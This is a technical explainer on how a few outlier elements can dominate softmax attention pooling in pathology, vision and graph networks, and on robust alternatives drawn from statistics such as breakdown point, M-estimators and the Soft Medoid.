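# Outliers in attention pooling: how a few elements dominate a softmax average, and robust alternatives

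## Attention pooling, outliers and how robustness is measured

Attention pooling turns a set of vectors into a single vector by taking a weighted average. The vectors may represent patches of an image, words of a text or the neighbours of a node in a graph. A neural network usually needs one summary of fixed length before it can make a prediction about the whole set. To compute the weights, a small trained function gives each vector a numerical score. The softmax function exponentiates the scores and divides each result by the sum of the results, which yields positive attention weights that sum to one.

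The exponential makes the weights very sensitive to differences in score. An element that scores far enough above the rest gets nearly all the weight, so the pooled vector is almost a copy of that element's contribution. This domination is useful when the element is the only piece of tumour in a tissue sample, but harmful when it is a smear of ink or something an attacker planted, because one bad input out of thousands then determines the prediction. Researchers have proposed robust aggregation, meaning pooling rules that limit how far a minority of elements can move the result. Much of the difficulty is that the tumour is also a minority of the sample, so these rules can also limit its influence.

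### Four ways to pool a set

A set has no order, so a pooling rule has to return the same vector whatever order the elements arrive in. Call the vector that element $i$ contributes its value, $v_i$, and let there be $n$ elements. Three simple rules are the sum, the mean and the maximum:

$$z_{\text{sum}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i,\qquad z_{\text{mean}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i,\qquad (z_{\text{max}})_m=\max_i\,(v_i)_m$$

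The maximum works on one coordinate $m$ at a time, so its output can combine pieces of several elements and equal none of them. Attention pooling replaces the fixed $1/n$ of the mean with weights that depend on the scores $s_i$:

$$z_{\text{att}}=\sum_{i=1}^{n} a_i v_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{e^{s_i}}{\sum_{j=1}^{n}e^{s_j}}$$

If all the scores are equal, the output is the mean of the values. If one score rises without limit while the others stay fixed, the output approaches that element's value.

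In theory, the choice of pooling rule matters less than one might expect. *Attention-based Deep Multiple Instance Learning* (Ilse, Tomczak and Welling, 2018) starts from a theorem that a function of a set ignores order exactly when it can be written as $g\left(\sum f(x)\right)$ for suitable functions $f$ and $g$. A companion theorem shows that the maximum, with suitable $f$ and $g$, can approximate any continuous function of this kind as closely as one likes. But these theorems do not establish which functions a network will learn from a few hundred examples, or how it will behave on a set unlike any in its training data.

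### One label for thousands of tiles

The historical reference form of attention pooling comes from that 2018 paper, and pathology offers the clearest example of the problem behind it. A scanned tissue slide can hold billions of pixels, too many for a network to process whole, so software cuts it into small square tiles. Hospital records usually contain one label for the slide, such as "tumour" or "no tumour", and none for individual tiles. Multiple instance learning is learning from data like this, where instances (the tiles) are grouped into bags (the slides) and only the bags have labels. In the standard formulation, each instance $k$ has a hidden label $y_k$ of 0 or 1, and the bag label is $Y=\max_k y_k$, so a single tumour tile makes the slide positive.

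The bags are large, and few of their tiles are positive. In CAMELYON16, a public collection of lymph node slides, *BagShift* (Yuan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) obtained a median of 5,137 tiles per slide and a maximum of 23,759. *No negatives needed* (D'Amato, van der Laak and Ciompi, 2025) found that the tumour covered a median of 0.4 per cent of the tissue in the collection's 160 positive slides, and less than 1 per cent in 91 of them.

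Mean pooling on the median slide would give the tumour about one part in 250 of the average. This is dilution, the opposite failure to domination: an important element loses its effect among many others. The maximum does not dilute, but Ilse and colleagues objected that it is fixed in advance, so it cannot adapt to the task, and that training directly on a maximum over tile labels runs into vanishing gradients (the error signal becomes too weak for the network to learn from). They proposed a weighted average with trained weights. Writing $h_k$ for the vector that represents tile $k$, the operator is

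$$z=\sum_{k=1}^{K} a_k h_k,\qquad a_k=\frac{\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_k)\}}{\sum_{j=1}^{K}\exp\{w^\top \tanh(V h_j)\}}$$

The score is the expression inside the exponential. A trained matrix $V$ maps the tile's vector to a list of $L$ numbers, and the hyperbolic tangent squeezes each into the range from −1 to 1. Each number is then multiplied by the corresponding entry of a trained vector $w$, which can be positive or negative, and the results are added. The score therefore cannot exceed the sum of the absolute entries of $w$, but this bound can be large because training sets $w$ and nothing in the operator keeps it small. The weights sum to one so that the size of the bag does not change the scale of the output. The value here is $h_k$ itself, so one vector determines both how much a tile counts and what it contributes.

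The paper also gives a gated version. The hyperbolic tangent is nearly a straight line between −1 and 1, which could limit what the score function can express, so the gated score multiplies in a second trained term, entry by entry:

$$s_k=w^\top\left(\tanh(Vh_k)\odot \mathrm{sigm}(Uh_k)\right)$$

where sigm is the sigmoid function, with outputs between 0 and 1. The attention operators matched the best existing methods on the classic benchmarks and beat other methods on two sets of real tissue images. Jung, Choi and Kim (2026), in *ReaMIL*, describe attention-based pooling as the standard that replaced fixed maximum and mean pooling in this field, and the main experiments in *BagShift* still use the gated version.

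Transformers, the architecture behind current language models and many image models, contain the same operation. *Attention, Please! Revisiting Attentive Probing Through the Lens of Efficiency* (2025) describes how, in a vision transformer, an extra vector called the class token gathers information from all the image patches. Trained matrices turn the class token into a query $q$ and every element into a key $k_i$ and a value $v_i$, in the notation of *Attention Sink in Transformers* (Su, Zhang and colleagues, 2026). The score is $s_i=q^\top k_i/\sqrt{d_k}$, where $d_k$ is the number of entries in each key, and the softmax and weighted average follow as before.

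A lighter variant puts a single trained query on top of a pretrained network and uses the same query for every image. *Learning Dynamic Evidence Routes for Vision Transformer Probing* (2026) uses this variant as a baseline.

### High scores and distant values

The word "outlier" covers two different things here. A high-score outlier is an element whose score lies far above the others. A distant outlier is an element whose value lies far from the others. To see why the difference matters, take one element $j$ and let $z_{-j}$ be the pooled vector without it. A line of algebra gives

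$$z-z_{-j}=a_j\,(v_j-z_{-j})$$

so the shift that the element causes is its attention weight times its distance.

Suppose 999 elements have score 0 and value 0, and one more is added. If the new element has a score of 10 and a value of 1, it takes about 96 per cent of the weight but moves the pooled result only to 0.96, because its value is close to the others. If it has a score of 0 and a value of 100, it takes a thousandth of the weight and moves the result to 0.1. The result moves far, to about 96, only when the new element is an outlier in both respects, with a score of 10 and a value of 100.

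An element with an ordinary score can still shift the average substantially if its value is far enough out. With a thousandth of the weight, a value of 100,000 shifts the result by 100. Many networks rule this out by design. Sun, Canziani and colleagues (2026) explain in *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* that in the Llama family of language models, a normalisation step rescales every vector to the same length before the attention block computes queries, keys and values. The trained matrices then limit how far out any value can lie, so an element among thousands also needs a high weight to shift the average substantially.

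A high-score outlier that is not distant still leaves little weight for the other elements, so most of their contribution is lost. Transformers produce many such elements. Su and colleagues survey more than 200 studies of attention sinks, which are tokens (word pieces or image patches) that receive a disproportionate share of the attention weight but carry little information and contribute little to the output.

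### Where outliers come from

Attackers create some outliers deliberately. In a graph neural network, each node (such as a scientific paper in a citation graph) updates its vector by pooling the vectors of its neighbours. In *Reliable Graph Neural Networks via Robust Aggregation*, Geisler, Zügner and Günnemann (2020) observed that an attacker who inserts a false link in effect adds an element to the set that the node pools. The attacker does not have to alter any existing data. In a follow-up, *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale*, Geisler, Schmidt and colleagues (2021) extended such attacks to graphs more than 100 times larger than those in earlier work, and again proposed a robust aggregation rule as the defence.

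Other outliers are faults in the data. Pathologists routinely outline the tumour area on a slide with a pen, as D'Amato and colleagues describe, and a tile full of ink looks nothing like tissue. Practitioners tend to expect attention to handle such tiles unaided. *Impact of tissue staining and scanner variation*, a comparison of pathology models, gives the natural filtering of noisy tiles as a reason for using attention. This works if the trained score function happens to give ink a low score, but a tile unlike anything in the training data can receive any score.

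Training also creates outliers, even without an attacker or faulty data. According to *The Life Cycle of a Massive Activation* (2026), every trained transformer examined so far has a handful of coordinates hundreds or thousands of times larger than is typical. These coordinates are concentrated at a single token position and are nearly the same whatever the input. Sun and colleagues trace the overlap between them and attention sinks to particular choices of architecture and training. One widely discussed explanation for the sinks is that the attention weights must sum to one, so when no element is relevant to a query, the network learns to put the weight somewhere harmless.

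### The rare element that should decide

Suppose a coordinate is 1 for a tumour tile and 0 for a healthy one. One positive slide in *BagShift* has 12 tumour tiles among 1,026, so the coordinate's mean is 0.012, its median is 0 and its maximum is 1. The maximum detects the tumour and the median misses it. If a fault gives one tile a value of 1 on a healthy slide of the same size, the median is still 0, which is now correct, but the maximum is wrongly 1. The median ignores both the tumour tiles and the faulty tile because they make up less than half of their slides.

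Yuan and colleagues show that a trained model's prediction can depend on very few tiles. On that slide, their attention models gave an average metastasis probability of 0.728 when they received all 1,026 tiles. A sample of 128 tiles from across the slide included only one of the 12 tumour tiles, yet the probability was 0.727. A sample of 128 neighbouring tiles included no tumour, and the probability fell to 0.275. This is only one slide, and the two samples also differ in their healthy tissue, so the whole gap cannot be attributed to a single tile. Still, the first sample's result is hard to explain unless that one tile counted for much more than 1/128 of the average.

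Jung and colleagues found something similar on lung cancer slides, where about 8 tiles out of roughly 6,000 were enough for 90 per cent confidence in the correct subtype. They had trained their model to concentrate its evidence in a few tiles, so the result is better evidence that such concentration is possible than that it is typical.

If an attacker can insert exact copies of the vectors that real tumour tiles produce, the doctored bag can contain the same vectors as a genuine one, and every pooling rule, robust or not, then returns the same output for both. A robust rule can only prevent an odd element from having a larger effect than a genuine one would.

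### Breakdown point, maximum bias and influence

Statisticians worked on the one-dimensional version of this problem long before neural networks used attention, and researchers studying robust pooling borrow their measures. For the five readings 4, 5, 6, 7 and 8, the mean and the median are both 6.

The breakdown point is the smallest fraction of elements that an adversary must replace to move the result arbitrarily far. Davies and Gather (2005) trace the idea to work by Hampel in 1968 and 1971, with a simplified version for finite samples from Donoho and Huber in the early 1980s. For a rule $t$ and a data set $X$ of $n$ points, Geisler and colleagues write it in their 2020 paper as

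$$\varepsilon^*(t,X)=\min_{1\le m\le n}\left\{\frac{m}{n}:\ \sup_{\tilde X}\lVert t(X)-t(\tilde X)\rVert=\infty\right\}$$

where $\tilde X$ ranges over all data sets that differ from $X$ in at most $m$ points. Replace the 8 with 1,000 and the mean jumps to 204.4, while the median stays at 6. One bad reading can take the mean anywhere, so its breakdown point is 1/5, and $1/n$ in general, which shrinks to zero as the set grows. The median gives way only when three of the five readings are bad. Its breakdown point is 3/5 here and approaches one half for large sets. Some authors count differently: Loh (2023), in *Robust statistics*, defines the breakdown point as the largest fraction that the rule tolerates, which gives 0 for the mean and 2/5 for the median on the same five readings.

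In large sets, a useful rule can have a breakdown point of at most one half, because beyond that the bad readings are the majority. This limit applies to rules whose result shifts with the readings when they all shift by the same amount. That condition excludes rules such as always returning zero, which never breaks down but is useless. A single bad element can break attention pooling, just as it can break the mean, and in attention pooling it may also be able to raise its own weight. The Soft Medoid, which the 2020 paper proposes, has a breakdown point of one half.

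Maximum bias measures how far the result can move when the adversary replaces a given number of points, even if that number is too small to cause breakdown. For the median of the five readings, it is 1 with one replacement (changing the 4 to anything above 7 makes the median 7) and 2 with two. For the mean, it is infinite with even one replacement. If replacements must stay within a range, such as 0 to 10, however, one replacement can move the mean by at most 1.6 and the median by at most 1, a much smaller difference than the breakdown points suggest.

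Real attacks look more like this bounded case. Geisler and colleagues concede that false links in a graph cannot add arbitrarily distant vectors, and they treat breakdown as a worst-case analysis. Bounded outliers can still distort the result. In their worked example of one attacked node, an outlier share of about 25 per cent pushed the ordinary aggregate outside the region that the clean neighbours span.

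Influence describes the effect of one extra point as a function of where that point lies. To measure it for the five readings, we add a sixth reading $x$, record how far the result moves, and multiply by six so that sets of different sizes are comparable. The influence on the mean is $x-6$, which has no limit. The influence on the median rises from −3 to 3 as $x$ goes from 5 to 7 and is constant outside that range, so a reading of 8 million has the same influence as a reading of 8. Bounded influence does not guarantee a high breakdown point. For example, a mean that first discards the top and bottom tenth of a large set has bounded influence, but it breaks down once the bad readings on one side outnumber the tenth it discards.

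## Theory: how one element takes over a softmax average

Two numbers decide whether an element dominates a softmax average: how far its score stands above the others, and how many others there are. In the simplest case, $n-1$ elements share one score and the remaining element scores higher by a gap $D$. The shared score cancels, and the top element's weight is

$$a=\frac{e^{D}}{e^{D}+n-1}$$

The formula contains only the gap between scores, so their absolute level doesn't matter. *Attention Sinks and Outliers in Attention Residuals* (2026) notes that lowering every score by the same amount leaves the total weight at one. A tile with a mediocre score can therefore dominate a slide if every other tile scores lower.

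The top element's odds, meaning its weight divided by the combined weight of the other elements, are $e^{D}/(n-1)$. Each extra point of score multiplies these odds by about 2.7, while doubling the number of other elements only halves them.

### How large a gap is enough

Vision transformers commonly cut an image into a 14 by 14 grid of 196 patches. If all the patches have the same score, each gets about 0.5 per cent of the weight. If one patch scores 0.7 higher than the others, it gets 1 per cent. It gets half of the weight with a lead of about 5.3 (the natural logarithm of 195), and 99 per cent with a lead of about 9.9.

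The lead an element needs grows with the logarithm of $n$, so it is only slightly larger in larger sets. The median CAMELYON16 slide has 5,137 tiles, 26 times as many elements, yet a tile there needs a lead of only 8.5 to get half the weight and 13.1 to get 99 per cent.

Trained models produce gaps on both sides of these thresholds. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) fed about 4,000 tokens of code to two language models, Gemma 2B and 7B. For each attention head (one of the attention operations running in parallel in a layer), they measured the spread between the highest and lowest score. The spread averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, with maxima of 14.8 and 32.7. When a query attends to all 4,000 tokens, a single token can take at most about 7 per cent of the weight if the spread is 5.7, but over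 99.8 per cent if it is 14.8.

Real rivals have unequal scores. Let $\Delta$ be the gap between the top element and the runner-up, and let $\delta$ be the share of the weight left over for everything else. A lemma that Horbatko (2026), in *Sessa*, proves along the way to other results gives a sufficient gap:

$$\Delta\ \ge\ \log\frac{n-1}{\delta}\quad\Longrightarrow\quad a_{\text{top}}\ \ge\ 1-\delta$$

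The lemma holds because each rival's exponential is at most $e^{-\Delta}$ times the top one, so the $n-1$ rivals together hold at most $(n-1)e^{-\Delta}$ of the weight. For 196 patches and $\delta=0.01$, the lemma requires a gap of 9.88. This is almost exactly the gap needed when all rivals have equal scores, because that is the worst case.

A much smaller gap can be enough when most rivals score far below the runner-up. If one rival sits 5 points below the top and the other 194 sit 20 points below, the top element already has 99.3 per cent. An exact condition has to count all the rivals, and *Text Capability Loss in Vision-Language Adaptation* (2026) does so with an aggregate gap:

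$$G=s_{\text{top}}-\log\sum_{j\neq \text{top}}e^{s_j},\qquad a_{\text{top}}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-G}}$$

This form also shows that a dominant element can keep most of its weight when its lead shrinks. An element with 99 per cent of the weight has $G\approx4.6$. If its score lead over every rival falls by 2, it still has 93 per cent of the weight.

Several elements can dominate together. *Spatial Induction Heads* (2026) extends the lemma to a group whose members all score above everything outside it. The lead they need depends logarithmically on the group's size, as it does on the size of the whole set. If ten of the 196 patches tie for the top score, a lead of 2.9 is enough to give them half the weight between them. An attacker who can insert copies of an element therefore needs a smaller lead for each copy.

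### What removing an element changes

The rule that an element shifts the result by its weight times its distance from the average of the rest follows from the fact that the weights sum to one. Deleting element $i$ leaves the ratios among the other weights unchanged, so each of them grows by a factor of $1/(1-a_i)$. The full average is then a mixture of two parts:

$$z=a_i v_i+(1-a_i)\,z_{-i}$$

Subtracting $z_{-i}$ from both sides gives the rule. Measuring the distance from the full result $z$ instead gives an equivalent form,

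$$z_{-i}-z=\frac{a_i}{1-a_i}\,(z-v_i)$$

which *CAOTE* (2025) proves for a practical purpose. A language model stores a key and a value for every token it has read, and engineers want to discard the tokens whose removal would change the output least. Go and Park (2026), in *PeekKV*, rank tokens by this quantity, and *DropKV* (2026) extends the formula to a whole set of discarded tokens, with their combined weight in place of $a_i$. The factor in front is 1 for an element with half the weight and 99 for one with 99 per cent. Even a small distance between such an element and the result therefore stands for a large change on removal.

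The mixture formula also shows that an attention sink whose value $v_i$ is close to zero shrinks the average of the other tokens without changing its direction, since $z\approx(1-a_i)z_{-i}$. In *Systematic Outliers in Large Language Models*, An, Zhao and colleagues (2025) found that sink tokens in LLaMA2-7B have small values, and that their queries and keys line up in two particular coordinates, which inflates the score. They therefore interpret these tokens as scaling factors that depend on the context.

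### Why a saturated softmax has tiny gradients

Training and most attacks on neural networks adjust scores by small steps, so they depend on the derivative of the result with respect to a score. *Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) gives the ingredients. A small rise in $s_i$ raises the element's own weight at the rate $a_i(1-a_i)$ and lowers each other weight $a_j$ at the rate $a_i a_j$. Multiplying these rates by the values and adding them up yields

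$$\frac{\partial z}{\partial s_i}=a_i\,(v_i-z)=a_i(1-a_i)\,(v_i-z_{-i})$$

The factor $a_i(1-a_i)$ is largest, at 1/4, when the element has half the weight. It falls towards zero as the weight approaches either 0 or 1. With equal rivals it equals

$$a(1-a)=\frac{1}{2+2\cosh\left(D-\log(n-1)\right)}$$

and *Benign Overfitting in Token Selection of Attention Mechanism* (2024) proves bounds of the same shape for attention during training. Among 196 patches, the factor is 0.005 when there is no gap, 0.25 at a gap of 5.3, 0.01 at 9.9 and 0.00006 at 15. The losing patches have small gradients as well. When the winner has 99 per cent, each of the other 195 has a weight of about 0.00005, and its derivative contains that weight as a factor.

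A network that has learned to put nearly all its attention on a pen mark therefore receives almost no correction through the scores during training. Veličković and colleagues suggest that the same effect may help keep score spreads moderate in trained models, because the gradient that lowers the other scores shrinks once attention is sharp.

A tiny gradient is poor evidence of robustness, though, because it describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose one patch has 99 per cent of the weight and an attacker replaces another patch with one that scores 10 points higher than the first. The new patch gets more than 99.99 per cent of the weight, although the gradient was close to zero before the change. For larger changes, it is more useful to know how far the scores can move. *Conic Certification of Transformer Attention* (2026) proves that if each score can move by at most $r$ in either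 direction, no weight can grow or shrink by more than a factor of $e^{2r}$, which is about 2.7 when $r=0.5$.

The derivative is also small when an element's value is close to the result, whatever its weight. *Mean Mode Screaming* (2026) proves that the gradients with respect to the scores are exactly zero when all values are equal. *Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) describes a milder case that misleads researchers who use gradients to find the important parts of a network. When two tokens carry nearly the same information, lowering the score of one shifts its weight to the other and the output barely changes, so neither token appears to matter, even though suppressing both would change the output.

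None of this protects the output from changes in the winner's value. The output changes with $v_i$ at the rate $a_i$, so when the winner has 99 per cent of the weight, nearly all of a change in its value reaches the output. In the pathology model of Ilse and colleagues, where one vector supplies both the score and the value, an attacker can exploit this even if the scores have stopped responding.

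### One unbounded element is enough for breakdown

Suppose the score is linear in the input, $s(x)=w^\top x$, the value is $x$ itself, and the length of $x$ is unbounded. An attacker replaces one element with $tu$, where $u$ is a direction with $w^\top u>0$, and increases $t$. Its score grows in proportion to $t$, so its weight tends to 1 and the average grows without bound along with $tu$. Because one element is enough, the breakdown point is $1/n$, the same as for the mean.

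The mean and the softmax average fail at very different speeds, however. In one dimension, with $w=1$ and 999 elements at 0, a single outlier has these effects:

| Position of the outlier | Mean of all 1,000 | Softmax average |
|---|---|---|
| −20 | −0.020 | −0.00000000004 |
| −1 | −0.001 | −0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.005 | 0.65 |
| 10 | 0.010 | 9.57 |
| 20 | 0.020 | 20.0 |

A distant outlier in the direction opposite to $w$ has almost no effect on the result, because its weight falls exponentially while its distance grows only linearly. An outlier at right angles to $w$ (possible only in two or more dimensions) has a score of 0 and an ordinary weight, so it moves the result as it would move the mean. Linear softmax pooling is therefore barely affected by distant elements opposite to $w$ but extremely sensitive to those along $w$. A network with several attention heads may not be protected in either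 direction, because an outlier that one head suppresses can dominate another.

Limiting the scores alone does not prevent breakdown. The hyperbolic tangent in the operator of Ilse and colleagues keeps every score within a fixed range, so a distant tile cannot take all the weight, but its weight cannot fall to zero either. Because the tile always keeps at least some fixed fraction of the weight, the average grows without limit as the tile moves farther away in any direction.

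### What normalised inputs change

Normalisation like that in the Llama models fixes the length of every input vector, which takes $t$ out of the attacker's hands. The scores then have a limit too. Veličković and colleagues prove that their spread is at most

$$2\,\sigma_Q\,\sigma_K\,\lVert y\rVert\,\max_i\lVert x_i\rVert$$

where $y$ is the vector that produces the query, and $\sigma_Q$ and $\sigma_K$ are the largest factors by which the trained query and key matrices can stretch a vector. With the input lengths fixed, a head can sharpen its attention beyond a certain point only if training enlarges these matrices.

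The values also limit where the pooled vector can lie. Richter and Wattenhofer (2020) emphasise in *Normalized Attention Without Probability Cage* that it lies in the convex hull of the values, because the weights are positive and sum to one. For three values in a plane, the hull is the triangle with corners at those values. This also holds without normalisation, but a distant outlier is then a corner of the hull and can stretch it without limit. If no value can be longer than $V$, no replacement can move the result by more than $2V$.

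By the strict definition, such a pooling rule never breaks down, because its output stays finite even if an attacker replaces every element. But its maximum bias can be large after a single replacement. Horbatko shows that when one element has a weight of at least $1-\delta$, the result lies within $2\delta V$ of that element's value. At a weight of 99 per cent, the distance is at most $0.02V$. One outlier can therefore move the output to anything the network is able to represent.

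An attacker limited to inputs of a fixed length can still achieve both a high score and a useful value, because with a single query the score depends on only one direction of the input. Suppose the value is the input itself, the highest score an input of the allowed length can reach is 20, and the other 195 patches score 0. A score of 9.9 then gives the attacker's input 99 per cent of the weight and requires a component along the score direction of about half the allowed length. By Pythagoras, the perpendicular component can still be 87 per cent of the full length, and the attacker can point it anywhere in the remaining dimensions. This assumes the attacker can set the vector freely; someone who can only edit pixels has less control.

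### The price of bounding the scores

If normalisation leaves too much room for domination, a designer can impose a tighter limit on the scores. When every score lies between $-B$ and $B$, the largest possible gap is $2B$, so no single weight can exceed

$$\frac{e^{2B}}{e^{2B}+n-1}$$

This limit applies equally to an ink smear and to the only tumour tile on a slide. It also shrinks as the set grows, as these values show for an image of 196 patches and for the median and largest CAMELYON16 slides:

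| Score limit $B$ | 196 patches | 5,137 tiles | 23,759 tiles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.7% | 0.14% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 67% | 7.3% | 1.7% |
| 5 | 99% | 81% | 48% |

With $B=3$, a single patch can still dominate an image's average, but a single tumour tile on the median slide can get at most 7 per cent of the weight. Whether that is enough for a correct diagnosis depends on how far the tumour tile's value lies from the values of healthy tiles.

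McFee, Salamon and Bello (2018), in *Adaptive pooling operators for weakly labeled sound event detection*, derived the bound for recordings whose labels state which sounds occur in a clip but not when. Their network predicts a probability for each short frame, and an earlier method of theirs pooled these probabilities with a softmax that also used them as scores. Because the scores lie between 0 and 1, no frame in a clip of $n$ frames can have a weight above $e/(e+n-1)$. For 1,000 frames this is about 0.27 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent under a plain mean. If the network is certain that one frame contains the sound and that the other 999 do not, the pooled probability is also about 0.27 per cent. To reach 50 per cent, about 27 per cent of the frames would have to be certain positives, however long the clip. McFee and colleagues conclude that this pooling behaves like plain averaging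 as the clip grows.

The same problem arises even without an explicit limit on the scores. Veličković and colleagues prove that whenever the scores stay within fixed limits, every weight shrinks in proportion to $1/n$ as the number of elements $n$ grows. They also show that a standard transformer with a finite vocabulary keeps its scores within such limits, so its attention must spread out on long enough inputs. In a small experiment, they trained one attention head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. Its accuracy was 98.6 per cent on sets of 16, 89.7 per cent on sets of 128, 53.8 per cent on sets of 1,024 and 12.4 per cent on sets of 16,384.

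A group that keeps a constant share of the set does not suffer this decline. If a fraction $p$ of the elements has the top score and the rest have the bottom score, the group's combined weight is

$$\frac{p\,e^{2B}}{p\,e^{2B}+1-p}$$

and $n$ does not appear. A tumour that makes up 0.4 per cent of the tiles, like its share of the tissue in the median positive CAMELYON16 slide, could reach 62 per cent of the weight with $B=3$. Faulty tiles that make up 0.4 per cent of a slide could reach 62 per cent too.

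### Temperature as the dial

The temperature $\theta$ divides every score before the softmax. If all the other elements have equal scores, the top weight becomes $e^{D/\theta}/(e^{D/\theta}+n-1)$. A low temperature magnifies the gaps between scores and brings the result closer to the top-scoring element alone, while a high one brings it closer to the plain mean. With 196 patches, for example, a patch that has half the weight at $\theta=1$ has 99.5 per cent at $\theta=0.5$ and 6.7 per cent at $\theta=2$.

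Networks can learn the equivalent of a temperature. Horbatko points out that multiplying all queries and keys by $c$ multiplies the scores by $c^2$, so training can sharpen the attention without an explicit temperature. McFee and colleagues' auto-pool operator makes the scaling explicit by multiplying the frame probabilities by a trained number $\alpha$ for each type of sound before the softmax. At $\alpha=0$ the operator gives the mean, and as $\alpha$ grows it approaches the maximum. If one frame has probability 1 and 999 others have probability 0, the first frame gets half the weight when $\alpha$ is about 6.9.

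A temperature that works for one number of elements can fail for another. Mohsenvand (2026), in *Attention at Absolute Zero*, tested this with a task from the card game SET: deciding whether two cards on the table complete a set with a card in hand. Attention ran over all pairs of table cards, and Mohsenvand set the network's weights by hand to rule out training error. A temperature tuned for 8 cards (28 pairs) began to give wrong answers at 48 cards (1,128 pairs), and one tuned for 32 cards began to fail at 256. With a temperature inversely proportional to the logarithm of the number of pairs, every answer was right up to 364 cards, the largest table tested.

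At a temperature of zero, the element with the top score gets all the weight, so dilution disappears. In another of Mohsenvand's experiments, a network had to find the item of highest priority in a set by comparing priorities and counting the results. Trained with a soft version of the count, it fell to 42 per cent accuracy on sets of 4,096. With the same trained parameters and a temperature of zero, it was right on at least 99.96 per cent of sets at every size, because it had learned the right comparisons and the soft count had blurred them.

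This works only if the right element has the top score. Mohsenvand also trained ordinary softmax networks on the task and found that their scores were off by a few thousandths of the priority range. Errors of that size are harmless among 16 items but enough to put the wrong item first among thousands. Veličković and colleagues give the same reason for not setting the temperature of an already trained transformer to zero. They lowered it only where the attention was too spread out, which raised accuracy in their experiment from 53.8 to 57.7 per cent on sets of 1,024 items and from 12.4 to 14.0 per cent on sets of 16,384.

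No positive temperature changes the order of the scores, so an ink smear that scores higher than the tumour tile always gets more weight, and lowering the temperature increases its advantage. At zero temperature, the smear takes all the weight, however small its lead. Adjusting the temperature to the set size can also help a faulty tile. At a fixed temperature of 1, a faulty tile needs a lead of 5.3 to take half the weight among 196 elements and 8.5 among 5,137, so a larger slide gives some protection. A temperature that falls with the logarithm of the set size keeps the required lead near 5.3 for both the tumour tile and the faulty one.

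## Theory: averages that a minority cannot capture

Even if the scores are limited or the temperature is changed, each score still comes from the element itself, so an attacker who controls an element also strongly influences its weight. In the averages that statisticians developed for bad data, an element's weight instead depends on how it compares with the rest of the set.

Hampel (1973), in *Robust Estimation*, reviewed error counts from engineering, medicine and seismology and concluded that data sets normally contain 5 to 10 per cent wrong values. The mean loses much of its precision even when the errors are mild. In an example Hampel takes from the statistician John Tukey, a tenth of the readings have three times the usual spread. The mean is then about 70 per cent efficient, so it needs roughly 1.4 times as many readings as the best estimator to be equally precise. A trimmed mean,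 which drops a fixed share of the readings at each end before averaging, stays above about 95 per cent efficiency with a trim of 6 per cent.

### Medians for vectors

Trimming and medians rely on sorting, and vectors have no natural order. The simplest workaround is the coordinate-wise median, which takes the median of each coordinate separately. It is highly robust, but its result depends on the choice of coordinates, as Grübel points out in *Orthogonalization of multivariate location estimators* (1996). For the three points (1, 0, 0), (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1), it gives (0, 0, 0), which lies outside the triangle they form. If we rotate the axes so that one is perpendicular to the triangle, the median moves into the triangle's plane.

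The geometric median (or spatial median) avoids this problem. It is the point $y$ with the smallest sum of distances $\sum_j\lVert x_j-y\rVert$ to the elements, and on a line it is the ordinary median. Each element pulls on it with the same strength at any distance, so a minority cannot move it arbitrarily far. Its breakdown point is one half, the maximum, and Geisler and colleagues credit the proof to Lopuhaa and Rousseeuw (1991), in *Breakdown Points of Affine Equivariant Estimators of Multivariate Location and Covariance Matrices*. The medoid minimises the same sum but only over the elements themselves, so it is always a member of the set.

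The more obvious approach of discarding apparent outliers and averaging the rest can be surprisingly weak in high dimensions. Donoho and Gasko (1992), in *Breakdown Properties of Location Estimates Based on Halfspace Depth and Projected Outlyingness*, found that various estimators of this kind have a breakdown point of at most $1/(d+1)$ in $d$ dimensions. For vectors with 512 coordinates, that limit is about 0.2 per cent.

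### M-estimators as reweighted averages

An M-estimator chooses the location $t$ that minimises a total loss $\sum_i\rho(x_i-t)$. Write $\psi$ for the slope of $\rho$. At the minimum the slopes add up to zero, and with $w(r)=\psi(r)/r$ this condition becomes

$$t=\frac{\sum_i w(x_i-t)\,x_i}{\sum_i w(x_i-t)}$$

The result is a weighted average, like attention pooling, but the weights depend on each element's distance from the result itself. An algorithm therefore starts from a rough guess for $t$, computes the weights, averages, and repeats. Different losses give different weights. Here they are for the numbers 0, 1, 2 and 100:

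| Estimator | Weight at distance $r$ from the estimate | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 1 | 25.75 |
| Median | $1/r$ | 1.5 |
| Huber, $k=1.5$ | 1 up to $k$, then $k/r$ | 1.5 |
| Welsch, $c=2$ | $e^{-r^2/c^2}$ | 1.0 |

The Huber estimator treats nearby elements as the mean does and limits the pull of distant ones. The 100 gets about 0.5 per cent of the weight, and its pull would be the same at 100 million. The Welsch weight falls so fast with distance that the 100 has practically no pull. Hampel proposed a compromise in which the pull grows with distance up to 2.5 times a robust measure of spread, stays constant up to 4.5 times, and then declines to zero at 9.5 times.

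Huber (1984) proved in *Finite Sample Breakdown of M- and P-Estimators* that the breakdown point is one half if the loss is symmetric and its slope is bounded and never decreases, as in the Huber estimator. The breakdown point is typically slightly lower for losses that level off, like Welsch's, because clean elements are spread out and incur some loss even at their own centre. The total loss can therefore be lower at a tight cluster of outliers, even if there are slightly fewer outliers than clean elements. The starting guess also matters, since the Welsch iteration in this example stays at 100 if it starts there.

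After normalisation, the Welsch weights are exactly a softmax with score $-(x_i-t)^2/c^2$, so a softmax can suppress outliers as sharply as it promotes them in ordinary attention.

### The Soft Medoid

A pooling rule inside a network has to be fast, and it needs useful gradients for training. Geisler and colleagues tried a differentiable version of the coordinate-wise median and an estimator based on covariances, and found both too slow. Some estimators designed for high dimensions let many false links through, perhaps because a node has too few neighbours. The medoid also trains poorly, since only the element it selects receives a gradient. Their Soft Medoid replaces that selection with a softmax over minus the summed distances:

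$$z=\sum_{i=1}^{n}a_i x_i,\qquad a_i=\frac{\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j-x_i\rVert\right)}{\sum_{q}\exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{j}\lVert x_j-x_q\rVert\right)}$$

The result approaches the medoid as the temperature $T$ approaches zero, and the mean as $T$ approaches infinity. It always lies in the convex hull of the elements, and it rotates and shifts with them.

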